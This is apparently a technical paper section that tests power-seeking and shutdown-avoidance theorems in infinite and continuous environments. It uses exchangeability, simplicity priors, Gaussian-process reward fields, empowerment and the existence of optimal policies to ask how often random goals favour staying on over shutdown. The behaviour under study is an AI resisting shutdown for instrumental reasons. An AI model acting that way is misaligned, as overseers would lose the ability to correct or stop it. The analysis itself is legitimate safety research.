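A distribution over reward functions is exchangeable if it stays the same whenever the rewards of finitely many states are permuted. This is the obvious condition to impose when we know nothing about an agent that distinguishes one state from another, but it is very restrictive when there are infinitely many states.

IID rewards are exchangeable, and so is any mixture of IID distributions. For example, suppose a single coin toss determines the distribution from which every reward is then drawn independently: uniform on 0 to 1 after heads, or uniform on 0 to 10 after tails. The rewards are exchangeable but not independent, because one reward of 7 implies that the coin landed tails, which changes the distribution of the others.

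*De Finetti's theorem and related results for infinite weighted exchangeable sequences* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2023) states that every exchangeable distribution on infinite sequences arises by first drawing a distribution P at random and then drawing each entry independently from P. Each exchangeable distribution corresponds to only one way of drawing P. Bruno de Finetti proved the theorem for sequences of zeros and ones in 1929, and Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage extended it far beyond zeros and ones in 1955. *Generalizing the de Finetti–Hewitt–Savage theorem* (Alam, 2020) covers still more general kinds of entries, but rewards are real numbers, so the classical version is enough.

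The sequence has to be infinite. Barber and colleagues give the example of two entries that are (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. This pair is exchangeable, but its entries never match. If they were independent draws that each equal 1 with probability p, they would match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least 1/2 for every p, so no mixture over p can produce this pair.

In a finite environment, giving equal probability to each member of a reward function's orbit produces an exchangeable distribution, so counting within an orbit is a special case of symmetric probability. Such a distribution need not be a mixture of IID distributions. In a countably infinite environment, however, every exchangeable distribution over rewards is such a mixture. An analyst who requires both permutation symmetry and a genuine probability distribution therefore returns, up to mixing, to the IID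 assumption that orbits had made unnecessary.

### A single choice with symmetric rewards

Suppose the agent chooses once among final states that fall into two groups, one with 1,000 states and the other with infinitely many. Rewards are IID and uniform between 0 and 1.

The probability that the first n states of the infinite group all have rewards below some number t < 1 is tⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The least upper bound of that group's rewards is therefore 1 with probability 1. The best reward among the 1,000 is below 1 with probability 1, so the infinite group has the higher value with probability 1. But the expected maximum of 1,000 uniform draws is 1000/1001, so the infinite group's average advantage is only 1/1001.

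With probability 1, no state in either group has a reward of exactly 1, so for every state there is a better one and the agent has no optimal choice. Taken literally, Turner and colleagues' definition of optimality probability therefore gives every action zero, so "wins" here has to mean "has the higher least upper bound". The preference also weakens quickly if the agent accepts slightly less than the best. If it accepts any reward of at least 0.99, the group of 1,000 contains an acceptable state with probability above 99.99%.

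As in the finite case, the probability of winning is the same for every continuous reward distribution. The gain is not, and distributions that are not continuous change both:

| Reward of each state | Probability that the infinite group is strictly better than the 1,000 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1 | about 0.001 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 1 | infinite |
| 1 with probability 1/1000, otherwise 0 | about 0.37 | about 0.37 |
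| 1 with probability 1/2, otherwise 0 | about 10⁻³⁰¹ | about 10⁻³⁰¹ |

Exponential rewards are unbounded, so the least upper bound of the rewards in the infinite group is infinite, while the highest of 1,000 rewards averages about 7.5. Turner and colleagues define POWER only for bounded rewards, to ensure that the average exists. With exponential rewards, POWER would be finite in a finite environment, but it is infinite over infinitely many states. In the last two rows, the top reward has positive probability, so the smaller group often contains it too and the groups tie.

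A single shutdown state does much worse than a group of 1,000. With uniformly distributed rewards, its average reward is 1/2, while the supremum of the rewards across the infinitely many alternatives is 1.

Any two infinite groups tie under every exchangeable distribution. For a fixed P, let the ceiling be the smallest number that a reward exceeds with probability zero, or infinity if there is no such number. With probability 1, the least upper bound of the rewards in each group is this ceiling. Mixing makes the ceiling random, but it is still the same for both groups. The previous section's off states and on states, both infinite in number, therefore tie. The shutdown rooms and working rooms of the endless corridor also tie, whatever order we list them in. Delay could break the tie if some rooms took longer to reach.

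Part of the finite theorem survives by the same reasoning. With probability 1, no state in a finite set of shutdown states has a reward above the shared ceiling, so under every exchangeable distribution infinitely many alternatives are at least as good as all of those shutdown states. The alternatives may only tie, however. For example, if a fair coin decides whether all states share one reward or have independent uniform rewards, a single shutdown state ties with the alternatives half the time and loses to infinitely many of them the other half.

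That half comes entirely from the mixing. Barber and colleagues also state the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, which concerns events that do not change when finitely many entries are reordered. Under IID draws, every such event has probability 0 or 1, and the distribution of a single reward determines which. One such event is that some state in this infinite group has a reward above 0.9.

### No symmetric distribution over single targets

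Many of the goals people have in mind are narrow, meaning the agent wants one particular outcome and is indifferent among the rest. We can give each final state the same chance of being the target if there are N + 1 of them, but not if there are infinitely many.

Suppose each state has the same probability p of being the agent's target. If p is positive, the probabilities of enough states add up to more than 1. If p is zero, the probabilities of all the states add up to zero, but they should add up to 1 because the agent is assumed to have a target.

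Suppose a wanted state has reward 1 and any other state has reward 0. By de Finetti's theorem, drawing rewards from an exchangeable distribution is then equivalent to drawing a bias p at random and tossing a coin with that bias for each state. The agent wants no states if p is zero and, with probability 1, infinitely many if p is positive. An exchangeable distribution therefore gives probability zero to agents that want a finite, nonzero number of states.

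The argument about p applies to any reward function with a unique best state, including those with rewards 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on that gave a tie between infinities. So no exchangeable distribution gives the set of such functions positive probability. A weaker kind of probability, which only has to add up over finitely many sets, could give each state zero and the whole list 1. But it would not determine the probability of an infinite set, such as the off states, and choosing that probability would be the same choice as picking an order for the list.

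### Targets that become less likely down a list

We have to give up symmetry to get an agent with one target. The simplest way is to put the final states in a list and make the k-th state the target with probability 1/2ᵏ. The probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1.

Shutdown is the goal with probability 1/2 if it comes first on the list and 1/2048, or about 0.05%, if it comes eleventh. The environment's states, actions and transitions are the same in both cases.

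The probability that the target falls in a given group of states also depends on the order of the list. If off states and on states alternate and an off state comes first, the target is an off state with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. If an on state comes first, that probability is 1/3. Symmetry no longer makes the two groups equally likely, and the order determines which is more likely.

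How fast the probabilities decline also matters. If the k-th state has probability 1/(k(k + 1)), the first still has probability 1/2, but the eleventh has 1/132, more than fifteen times as much as before.

In any such list, at most 100 states can have a probability of 1/100 or more of being the target, since the probabilities sum to 1. A state chosen without regard to the list is therefore very unlikely to be among them. This would support the usual conclusion if shutdown were an arbitrary state, but designers name it, discuss it and build special mechanisms for it, so it may well be near the top of the list.

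Barber and colleagues study a weaker form of exchangeability, in which each entry has its own weight function and the distribution becomes exchangeable after we divide the weights out. The 1/2ᵏ example fits this pattern if a reward of 1 at the k-th state has weight 1/2ᵏ and a reward of 0 has weight 1, because dividing by these weights makes all the targets equally likely in weight. They show that a version of de Finetti's theorem holds for some sequences of weights, but it fails for the weights in this example. If we start with a fair coin and make independent draws with the same weights, the agent wants the k-th state with probability 1/(2ᵏ + 1). It then wants about 0.76 states on average, sometimes none and sometimes several. No mixture of such independent draws yields exactly one target every time.

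### Goals with short descriptions

A simplicity prior orders the goals in a more principled way. It gives a goal the weight 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies the goal. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1. The list above is a crude case in which the k-th target takes k bits to describe. An efficient code for numbers needs only slightly more than log₂ k bits, so under a realistic simplicity prior the weights fall much more slowly than 2⁻ᵏ.

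The order now depends on the language of the programs. Shutdown ranks near the top in a language with a built-in word for it, and much lower in one where it has to be described through the machine's physical configuration. Translating between two languages changes the length of a description by at most a fixed number of bits, but even ten bits is a factor of 1,024.

A simplicity prior also weakens the swap argument. If a reward function that favours shutdown has an L-bit description, we can describe its partner, in which shutdown and the alternative Aₖ have traded rewards, by adding c bits of instructions for making a swap and a code for k. The weights of the codes for k add up to at most 1, so these descriptions guarantee all the partners together at most 2⁻ᶜ of the original's weight, or 1/1024 if c is 10. Extra alternatives strengthened the counting argument, but they don't raise this limit.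 The instructions also have to identify the relevant states, which takes more bits in a complicated environment.

This doesn't show that shutdown is the more likely goal. The bound covers only descriptions produced by the swap, and many of the partners may have much shorter ones. For example, "write a novel" can be described directly, without describing "shut down" and then exchanging two states. To compare the two sides, we would need to know the lengths of the actual descriptions. Whether real agents' goals follow a simplicity prior is a separate question.

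## Random goals over a continuous space

A robot's position or speed can take more values than an infinite list can hold, so a random goal is a random function on an interval or a region of space. Drawing an independent reward for every point, under the IID assumption, doesn't work. The usual fixes require deciding which points are close enough to have similar rewards.

### An independent reward for every point

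The earlier corridor is 1000 centimetres long, and stopping in the first centimetre switches the robot off. Suppose each position's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A construction by Andrei Kolmogorov provides a distribution over these rewards that assigns a probability to every event depending on at most countably many positions. For example, the rewards at 3, 50 and 700 centimetres are all above 1/2 with probability 1/8.

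The rewards in the shutdown zone and in the rest of the corridor have the same least upper bound, 1, just as any two infinite groups of states tied under exchangeable rewards. But many questions about the robot depend on uncountably many positions. For example, the corridor has a *best* position only if some position has a reward of exactly 1, and the probability of this event is undefined. Checking countably many positions can't determine whether it occurs, because with probability 1 none of them has a reward of 1, and the uncountably many others may or may not include one that does.

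A moving robot causes a more serious problem. It collects reward continuously, so its total reward is an integral, the area under the graph of reward against time. The integral exists only if the graph is *measurable*, which roughly means that a function with finitely many steps matches it closely except on a set of very small total length. Independent rewards vary too erratically between nearby times for a step function to match them this way. Hammond and Sun (2006), in *Joint Measurability and the One-way Fubini Property*, recall that the non-measurable functions have outer measure one. This means that every event containing all of them has probability 1, so we can't dismiss them as rare exceptions.

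We can extend the distribution so that nearly every reward function becomes measurable, but we can then choose the extension to give any average reward we like. To see this, we can choose a function h, say 0 on the left half of the corridor and 1 on the right half, and consider all the reward functions that differ from h at only countably many positions. On any countable set of positions, these functions take every possible combination of values, so any event in Kolmogorov's construction that excludes them all has probability zero. We can therefore extend the distribution so that the robot's reward function belongs to this collection with probability 1. The reward at each position is still uniform and independent of the others, yet the robot's average reward on a trip through the right half is certain to be 1. With another h it would be certain to be 0. Sun and Zhang (2008) report this result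 in *Individual Risk and Lebesgue Extension without Aggregate Uncertainty* and call the claim that follows from it absurd.

The standard safeguard is to require *joint measurability*. It treats reward as one function of two inputs, the position and the outcome of the random draw, and requires that function to be measurable. We can then average over positions and over draws in either order. But independence now forces the rewards to be constant, as a short calculation shows for uniform rewards:

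1. Let M be the average reward over some interval of the corridor. The variance of M is the average, over all pairs of positions in the interval, of the covariance between their rewards.
2. Two different positions have independent rewards, so their covariance is zero. Pairs that consist of the same position twice lie on the diagonal of a square, which has no area and adds nothing to the average.
3. M therefore has variance zero, so it equals 1/2 with probability 1.
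4. This holds simultaneously for all intervals with rational endpoints, since there are only countably many of them. A function whose average is 1/2 over all these intervals equals 1/2 at almost every position.

The rewards were supposed to be uniform between 0 and 1, so no jointly measurable model can make them independent. Joseph Doob noted a similar result for IID values, and *The exact law of large numbers via Fubini extension* (Sun, 2006) covers a much weaker form of independence, in which the value at almost every point need only be independent of the value at almost every other. Hammond and Sun give a shorter proof. They show that, at almost every point, the value of such a process is independent of the value of any jointly measurable function. If the process were itself jointly measurable, its value at almost every point would be independent of itself, which is possible only if that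 value is constant.

Economists have the same difficulty when they model a continuum of people who each face an independent risk. Sun's remedy is a *Fubini extension*, which enlarges the collection of events so that independence is compatible with averaging in either order. Ordinary length on an interval is too restrictive for this, but Sun and Zhang construct an extension of it that works. Mathematicians still build on the idea, as in *Brownian motion on the Fubini extension space and applications* (2025).

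In a Fubini extension, independent risks cancel exactly. If each house in a continuum has a 1% risk of fire, exactly 1% of the houses burn, which is useful for modeling insurance. *Conditional Exact Law of Large Numbers and Asymmetric Information Economies* (2014) includes a version that requires only uncorrelated values with finite variance. For a robot's goals, the cancellation removes what we wanted to study, because Sun and Zhang's result implies that uniform IID rewards average exactly 1/2 over every stretch of the corridor. With probability 1, the robot therefore has no reason to prefer moving around in one stretch over another.

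### Dividing space into cells

A simpler repair is to divide the space into cells and draw one reward for each cell. Suppose a robot chooses a permanent cruising speed from either a slow range of 1 to 10 centimetres per second or a fast range of 10 to 100. If the cells have equal width, the slow range might contain 10 cells and the fast range 100. With IID rewards from a continuous distribution, the best speed is in the fast range with probability 100/110 = 10/11.

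Finer cells don't change this number, because both ranges gain cells in the same proportion. More generally, as equal cells shrink, the probability that a region contains the best cell approaches the region's share of the total length, area or volume. The grid therefore restores a definite majority, which independent points could not provide.

The size of the preference does change. The expected maximum of n uniform draws is n/(n + 1), so with 10 slow and 100 fast cells, the fast range's average advantage is 100/101 − 10/11, or about 0.081. The table's last column gives the probability that the best fast speed beats the best slow speed by more than 0.01.

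| Slow cells | Fast cells | Fast range is better | Average advantage | Better by more than 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.909 | 0.081 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.909 | 0.0089 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.909 | 0.0009 | 0.00004 |

If driving fast reduced the reward by 0.01, say through extra wear, the first robot would usually still drive fast and the last one almost never would. Similarly, on a fine grid, most goals would favour a large region over a smaller shutdown zone if avoiding shutdown carried no penalty, but even a tiny penalty could outweigh the large region's advantage.

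The average advantage is also the difference in POWER between a state from which the robot can choose any fast speed and one from which it can choose any slow speed. Turner and colleagues describe optimality probability as measuring "median" optimal value, while POWER depends on the mean. The two measures can rank options differently, as in the earlier detour example. As the grid becomes finer, they rank the options the same way but differ greatly in how much the choice appears to matter.

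The advantage vanishes for every bounded reward distribution, because the best reward in both ranges approaches the same upper bound. For exponential rewards with mean 1, the average advantage approaches ln 10 instead. The expected maximum of n such draws is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, so the average advantage is about 2.26 in the first row of the table and 2.30 in the other two. But POWER is again infinite for both ranges in the limit.

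When cell rewards are independent, a robot that divides its time equally among n cells has an average reward with a standard deviation of about 0.29/√n, which is 0.09 for 10 cells and 0.009 for 1,000. On a fine grid, every long route therefore has an average reward of nearly 1/2, as in the Fubini extension, while a robot that parks in the best cell gets nearly 1. Parking looks much better than patrolling for almost every goal, but only because we assumed that a goal can assign a high reward to one cell and none to its neighbour.

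### The choice of coordinate

Whether cells have equal width depends on the coordinate. We measured speed in centimetres per second, but an engineer might record its logarithm or the time the robot takes to cover a metre. All three coordinates describe the same set of speeds, but cells of equal width in one have unequal widths in the others.

| Coordinate with equal cells | Size of slow range : fast range | Probability that the best speed is fast |
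|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy | 1 : 100 | 100/101 |
| Speed | 1 : 10 | 10/11 |
| Logarithm of speed | 1 : 1 | 1/2 |
| Time per metre | 10 : 1 | 1/11 |

Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so the fast range runs from 100 to 10,000 units of energy and the slow range from 1 to 100. Time per metre is proportional to 1 divided by speed, so most of the time-per-metre scale lies in the slow range, and most goals on that scale favour driving slowly.

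The effect can be even stronger near a standstill. Suppose the robot can choose any speed above 0 and up to 100 centimetres per second, and speeds below 1 count as "nearly stopped". If the cells have equal widths in speed, the best speed is nearly stopped with probability 1/100. On a logarithmic scale, the speeds from 1 to 100 span a finite length, but those between 0 and 1 span an infinite one, because the steps from 1 to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.01 and so on all have the same length. The nearly stopped range then contains infinitely many cells and the faster range only finitely many, so with continuous IID rewards, some nearly stopped speed is better than every faster one with probability 1.

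This is a version of an old problem with the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally likely if nothing distinguishes them. The problem doesn't arise for a finite list of states, because renaming the states can't change how many there are. Here, the environment's dynamics are the same in all four coordinates, so they don't determine which scale the cells should divide evenly.

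### Rewards that vary smoothly

Cells are also unnatural because two very close positions have the same reward if they share a cell but unrelated rewards if a boundary separates them. A random field avoids this because the correlation between rewards falls gradually with distance.

The most common example is a *Gaussian process*, a random function whose values at any finite list of points have a joint normal distribution. Its mean and its *kernel* determine it. The kernel k(x, y) gives the covariance between the rewards at x and y. *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) describes the kernel as defining nearness or similarity between points. A kernel is *stationary* if it depends only on the displacement x − y, so that it is the same in every part of the space.

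In the widely used squared exponential kernel, the covariance at distance r is

k(r) = exp(−r² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ is the length scale. This gives each reward a variance of 1. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of one length scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three, so positions several length scales apart have almost independent rewards.

Rasmussen and Williams also describe the length scale ℓ by how often the function rises past its mean, which is on average 1/(2πℓ) times per unit of distance. In the 1000-centimetre corridor, a reward function with a length scale of 10 centimetres does this about 16 times, and one with a length scale of 100 centimetres only once or twice, so the corridor has a limited number of separate regions where the reward is above the mean.

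The exponential kernel, exp(−r/ℓ), also has a length scale, but its functions are continuous without being smooth. Once such a function crosses a level, it crosses that level again infinitely often within any distance, however short. Both kernels belong to the Matérn family, which has a separate parameter for roughness. Rasmussen and Williams report that the statistician Michael Stein considers the squared exponential too smooth to be realistic for many physical processes. Roughness can matter as much as length scale, but nobody has measured it for the goals that future machines might have.

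A random field with a continuous kernel can be jointly measurable, because nearby rewards are no longer independent. With either of these two kernels, a robot's total reward along a route is therefore well defined. Its reward function also has a highest point in any closed and bounded region, so a robot that makes a single choice there has a best option. The coordinate problem remains, because a field that is stationary in speed isn't stationary in the logarithm of speed, so choosing a stationary kernel still means choosing a scale.

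### How many different rewards a region contains

A region contains infinitely many points, but a smooth reward function gives only a limited number of them substantially different rewards. *Covering numbers* make this precise. The distance that matters is the typical difference between two rewards:

d(x, y) = √E[(R(x) − R(y))²]

The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of balls of radius ε, measured by d, needed to cover the region. If N(ε) is 40, 40 positions can represent every other position with a typical error in reward of at most ε.

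Two classical theorems relate covering numbers to the expected highest reward of a Gaussian process with mean zero. Sudakov's lower bound, as Chen and Jin (2020), in *Random Processes and Chaining*, state it, says that for every ε

E[max R] ≥ c · ε · √(ln N(ε))

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the process. Dudley's upper bound, which Vershynin (2026), in *Chaining*, also proves, adds up the contributions from all values of ε:

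E[max R] ≤ C · ∫ √(ln N(ε)) dε

The square root of the logarithm appears because the highest of n independent standard normal draws is roughly √(2 ln n) when n is large. The lower bound comes from a set of points at least ε apart, whose rewards differ enough that the highest is nearly as large as if they were independent. The upper bound comes from *chaining*, which reaches each point through a series of ever finer approximations and bounds the change in reward at each step.

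With the squared exponential kernel, two positions are at distance d = 1 when their correlation is 1/2, which happens about 1.18 length scales apart. One ball of radius 1 therefore covers about 2.35 length scales of the corridor:

| Length scale | Balls of radius 1 needed for 1000 cm | √(ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cm | 5 | 1.27 |
| 10 cm | 43 | 1.94 |
| 1 cm | 425 | 2.46 |

Making the length scale a hundred times shorter roughly doubles the lower bound at ε = 1. The expected best reward, which is what POWER measures for a single choice, therefore grows with the size of a region, but very slowly once the region is many length scales long. This expectation is finite in the corridor, even though normal draws are unbounded.

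The two bounds concern the size of the best reward. They don't give the probability that one region has a better reward than another. That probability depends on how shutdown fits into the space.

### How length scale affects shutdown

Suppose a robot can either enter a single shutdown state or choose a final position in a 10 by 10 region. To simplify the calculation, replace the smooth reward field with square patches that each have one reward, and let the rewards of the patches and the shutdown state be IID and uniform between 0 and 1.

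| Side of a patch | Patches in the region | Probability that shutdown is best | Region's average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1/101 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 4 | 1/5 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The robot can reach the same positions in every row. In the last row, each possible goal gives every position in the region the same value, so the whole region counts as one alternative to shutdown. Anyone who argues that the robot has more options when it stays on has to say whether its possible goals are fine-grained enough to give different positions different values.

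Enlarging the region restores the usual result if the patches stay the same size. A 100 by 100 region with patches of side 10 has 100 patches, and shutdown is best with probability 1/101 again. As the region grows without limit, this probability tends to zero. If the patches grow in proportion to the region, perhaps because a robot with a whole country to explore has goals about provinces instead of rooms, the probability stays the same.

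The result changes when shutdown is part of the same continuous space. Suppose the corridor is a closed circular track and one of its 1000 centimetres is the shutdown zone. Suppose also that the random reward function is continuous, has a single highest point with probability 1, and keeps the same distribution when we rotate the track. The highest point is then equally likely to be anywhere on the track, so for every length scale it lies in the shutdown zone with probability 1/1000.

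In the straight corridor, the shutdown zone is at one end, and ends are special. If the length scale is far shorter than a centimetre, the probability is again close to 1/1000. If it is far longer than the corridor, the result depends on the kernel:

- With the squared exponential kernel, a reward function that varies so slowly looks almost like a straight line. A sloping line has its highest point at one end or the other, each with probability 1/2. Shutdown is therefore best for nearly half of all goals, although it takes up a thousandth of the corridor.
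- With the exponential kernel, the reward function looks like a very flat Brownian path, the random path of a diffusing particle. Paul Lévy's arcsine law says that the highest point of such a path lies in the first fraction p of its length with probability (2/π) arcsin √p. For p = 1/1000 this is about 0.02.

The probability that the robot wants shutdown is thus near 0.1%, 2% or 50% under three reasonable-looking descriptions of smooth goals. In the straight-line case, the reward is nearly linear in a single feature, the robot's position, and such rewards are generally highest at extreme positions. The preferences in that case are also weak. If the length scale is 100 times the length of the corridor, the rewards at the corridor's two ends typically differ by about a hundredth of the standard deviation of a single reward, so a small penalty at either end could determine which end the robot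 prefers.

Researchers can replace these assumptions with evidence by estimating the kernel from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from examples of what it does. Many reward functions usually fit the same examples, so researchers need some prior assumption to choose among them. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), by Sergey Levine, Zoran Popović and Vladlen Koltun, uses a Gaussian process over features of the state as this prior. It estimates the rewards together with the kernel's parameters, including how strongly each feature affects similarity. The reward can change quickly as a feature with a short length scale varies, while a feature with a very long length scale hardly affects it.

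Distance in feature space need not resemble physical distance. Two charging points at opposite ends of a building may have identical features and hence identical rewards, while the two sides of a locked door may have very different rewards. Covering numbers computed from such a kernel would measure how many kinds of place matter to a goal, rather than floor area. But a kernel learned from demonstrations describes the demonstrators' goals on the tasks they performed. To use it for an arbitrary machine, we would have to argue that the machine's goals have a similar structure to the demonstrators' goals.

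### Empowerment

*Empowerment* measures an agent's influence over its future without using a reward function. Suppose an operator sends a message by choosing a robot's next T actions, and a receiver sees only the robot's final state. Empowerment is the *capacity* of this channel, the most information per use that the operator can send reliably. For a fixed starting state, it is the maximum of the mutual information I(X; U) over all probability distributions of the action sequence U, where X is the final state.

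In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the robot can be in after T actions. The agent that began with a choice among four final states has 2 bits of empowerment at the start and 0 bits once it has shut down.

In a continuous space without noise, empowerment can be infinite. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment* that a real number of unlimited precision can store any amount of information. An operator who can place the robot exactly could encode a whole library in the decimal places of its position. A robot free to stop anywhere in one centimetre would then have the same infinite empowerment as one free to stop anywhere in ten metres, much as the two intervals have the same cardinality.

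Noise makes the value finite. Suppose one action moves the robot by a distance whose variance the operator must keep at or below P, and the environment adds normally distributed noise with variance N. The capacity is then

½ log₂(1 + P/N)

At a signal-to-noise ratio P/N of 100, this is about 3.3 bits, the same as a noise-free choice among ten positions. The noise limits resolution as a grid would, because the receiver has difficulty distinguishing positions much closer together than the noise's standard deviation.

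Giving the robot ten times the reach multiplies P by 100 and raises the capacity to 6.6 bits. As the noise shrinks, both capacities grow without limit, but the difference between them approaches log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. This equals ln 10, the advantage we found for ten times as many cells under exponential rewards, converted into bits. The two match because the expected maximum of n exponential draws is about ln n + 0.58 when n is large. For a single noise-free choice, empowerment therefore ranks states in the same order as POWER does under IID exponential rewards. Uniform rewards give the same order, but the POWER values for 1,000 and 10,000 options are nearly equal.

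Empowerment also treats coordinates differently. Recording the final speed on a logarithmic scale doesn't change how much information it carries, so the capacity stays the same. The capacity does depend on how the noise varies with speed. If the error is always about 1 centimetre per second, the fast range contains roughly ten times as many distinguishable speeds as the slow range. If the error is always about 1% of the speed, the two ranges contain equally many. How the ranges compare therefore depends on the robot's motors, which an engineer can measure.

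An operator with several controls has to divide the available power among them. The best division, called *water-filling*, gives more power to the directions with less noise and none to those that are too noisy. For two independent directions with noise variances 1 and 4 and a total power of 5, the first gets power 4 and the second gets power 1, so that noise plus power equals 5 in each. The capacity is then about 1.3 bits. With a total power of 2, all of it goes to the first direction and the capacity is about 0.8 bits.

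*A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) applies the rule to the robot's motion near its present state. A matrix F describes how small changes in the action sequence change the final state, and the covariance of the final state is

Σₓ = F Σᵤ Fᵀ + Σₙ

Here Σᵤ is the covariance of the actions and Σₙ is the covariance of the noise. Water-filling finds the Σᵤ that maximises ½ ln |Σₓ|, and subtracting ½ ln |Σₙ| gives the capacity in nats. The classical controller repeatedly estimates the empowerment of the current state, works out which action moves the robot towards higher empowerment, and applies that action. Its trial actions vary around an average of zero, whereas the new method also lets the average action sequence vary, so that planned movement can affect the capacity.

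An agent's influence can remain limited however long its horizon. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby, 2017) derives the capacity for linear systems with normally distributed noise and incomplete observations, and shows that it stays bounded as the control signal gets longer. For a simple discrete example, suppose a robot's displacement halves at each step before the next push, each push has a variance of at most 100, and every step adds fresh noise of variance 1. The capacity is 3.3 bits for one push and 3.7 for two, and it approaches 4.1 as the number of pushes grows, because the earliest pushes have almost no effect on the final position.

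Outside such special cases, empowerment is hard to compute. Salge and colleagues wrote in 2013 that no analytic solution was known for a general continuous channel, and they focused on a fast approximation that treats the system as nearly linear with Gaussian noise. Turner and colleagues also argue that POWER matches intuition in some situations where empowerment does not.

Empowerment ranks staying on above shutdown. A robot that can no longer act has a capacity of zero, however large the shutdown zone is and wherever the robot stopped, while a robot that can still influence its state has a positive capacity. But empowerment measures influence, and a robot's goal may not require much of it. In the 10 by 10 region with a single patch, a robot that stays on can reach many distinguishable positions and has high empowerment, yet half of its possible goals favour shutdown.

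## Discounting, endless horizons and missing optimal policies

In most of the examples so far, the agent makes only one choice. An agent that acts over many steps in an infinite environment may have no optimal policy, and the theorems, which describe optimal policies, then don't apply. Discounting usually restores an optimal policy, but it also limits how much a larger environment can strengthen the case against shutdown.

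### When a best policy exists

Suppose rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. Let V(s) be the least upper bound of the total discounted reward the agent can get from state s. It satisfies Bellman's equation,

V(s) = R(s) + γ × sup E[V(next state)]

where sup is the least upper bound over the actions available in s. Getting from this equation to an optimal policy takes three steps:

1. The equation needs a solution. If two guesses for V differ by at most d, putting them into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most γd. Repeating this shrinks the difference to nothing, so exactly one bounded function solves the equation.
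2. In every state, some action has to reach the least upper bound.
3. The chosen actions, one per state, have to form a policy for which probabilities and averages make sense.

If each state has finitely many actions, at least one of them is best, and if the states are countable, any choice of one action per state is a valid policy. An endless row of rooms with finitely many actions in each therefore has an optimal policy for every bounded reward function and every discount factor γ below 1.

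When states or actions form a continuum, the last two steps can fail. *On the Convergence of Optimal Actions for Markov Decision Processes* (2015) notes that Bellman's equation does not guarantee an optimal policy without further conditions on rewards and transitions. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) gives two standard lists of conditions, which appear in textbooks by Dimitri Bertsekas and Steven Shreve and by Onésimo Hernández-Lerma and Jean Lasserre. Both lists require the set of actions in each state to be compact, which for a set of real numbers means closed and bounded. A robot that may choose any speed below 100, and whose reward is its speed, has no best action because its action set does not include the upper endpoint.

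The first list also requires *weak continuity*, meaning that the expected value of any bounded continuous function of the next state must change continuously with the present state and action. The reward must be upper semicontinuous, which means that it may jump up at a single point but not down. For example, a reward for standing at exactly 500 centimetres is upper semicontinuous. If a robot is instead rewarded for being as close as possible to 500 centimetres without standing on it, the reward jumps down at that point, and the robot has no best position.

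The second list puts a stricter condition on the environment. The probability of landing in *any* given set of positions must change continuously with the action. A robot that moves exactly as far as commanded does not meet this condition, because its chance of landing on the 500-centimetre mark jumps from 0 to 1 at the one command that takes it exactly there. A robot whose movements include some normally distributed error does meet it. The error averages over nearby positions, and rewards here depend only on the state, so this robot has an optimal policy for every bounded, measurable reward function, even a discontinuous one.

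These conditions fit the random fields of the previous section well. With either kernel discussed there, even a robot that moves exactly as commanded has an optimal policy in a closed corridor of finite length.

An optimal policy may also fail to exist when rewards are unbounded. Suppose γ is 1/2 and an agent that stops at step n receives 2ⁿ × n/(n + 1) at every step from then on. The factor 2ⁿ cancels the discounting up to step n, while n/(n + 1) keeps increasing, so stopping one step later is always slightly better and no stopping time is best.

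The third step is the most technical. With a continuum of states, a policy has to be measurable, or the probability of what happens next may be undefined. *Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities* (2012) uses the Arsenin–Kunugui theorem to obtain a measurable choice from compact action sets. *On Markov Decision Processes with Borel Spaces and an Average Cost Criterion* (2019) points out that without some such condition, there may be no policy that is measurable in the usual (Borel) sense, let alone an optimal one. Bertsekas and Shreve developed a remedy, which is to allow *universally measurable* policies, a larger class for which every probability distribution on the states still gives well-defined probabilities. At least one such policy always exists.

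If no policy is optimal, we can settle for one whose value is within some small ε of the least upper bound. When γ is below 1, the agent can do this by choosing actions that each fall short of the best by at most ε(1 − γ), since the discounted shortfalls then add up to at most ε. We can then redefine optimality probability as the probability that some ε-optimal policy takes a given action, though two competing actions may both qualify for the same goal.

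### A chain with no best time to stop

Suppose an agent can either continue along a row of waiting states or stop permanently. Waiting gives no reward. If the agent stops at step n, where n is 1, 2, 3 and so on, it receives a reward of 1 − 1/(n + 1) at that step and at every later one.

It is convenient to multiply total discounted reward by 1 − γ, so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth exactly 1. With this normalisation, stopping at step n is worth

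γⁿ × n/(n + 1)

Stopping at step n + 1 is better than stopping at step n when γ is greater than 1 − 1/(n + 1)², so the best stopping step is close to 1/√(1 − γ).

| γ | Best stopping step | Normalised value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.547 |
| 0.99 | 9 or 10 (a tie) | 0.822 |
| 0.999 | 31 | 0.939 |
| 1 | none | as close to 1 as we like |

At γ = 1 only the long-run average matters, so delay has no penalty and stopping later is always better. No policy averages 1, and the policy that never stops averages 0. The lecture slides *Infinite Horizon Average Cost MDPs* use the same example, with slightly different numbering, to show that an average-reward problem need not have an optimal policy.

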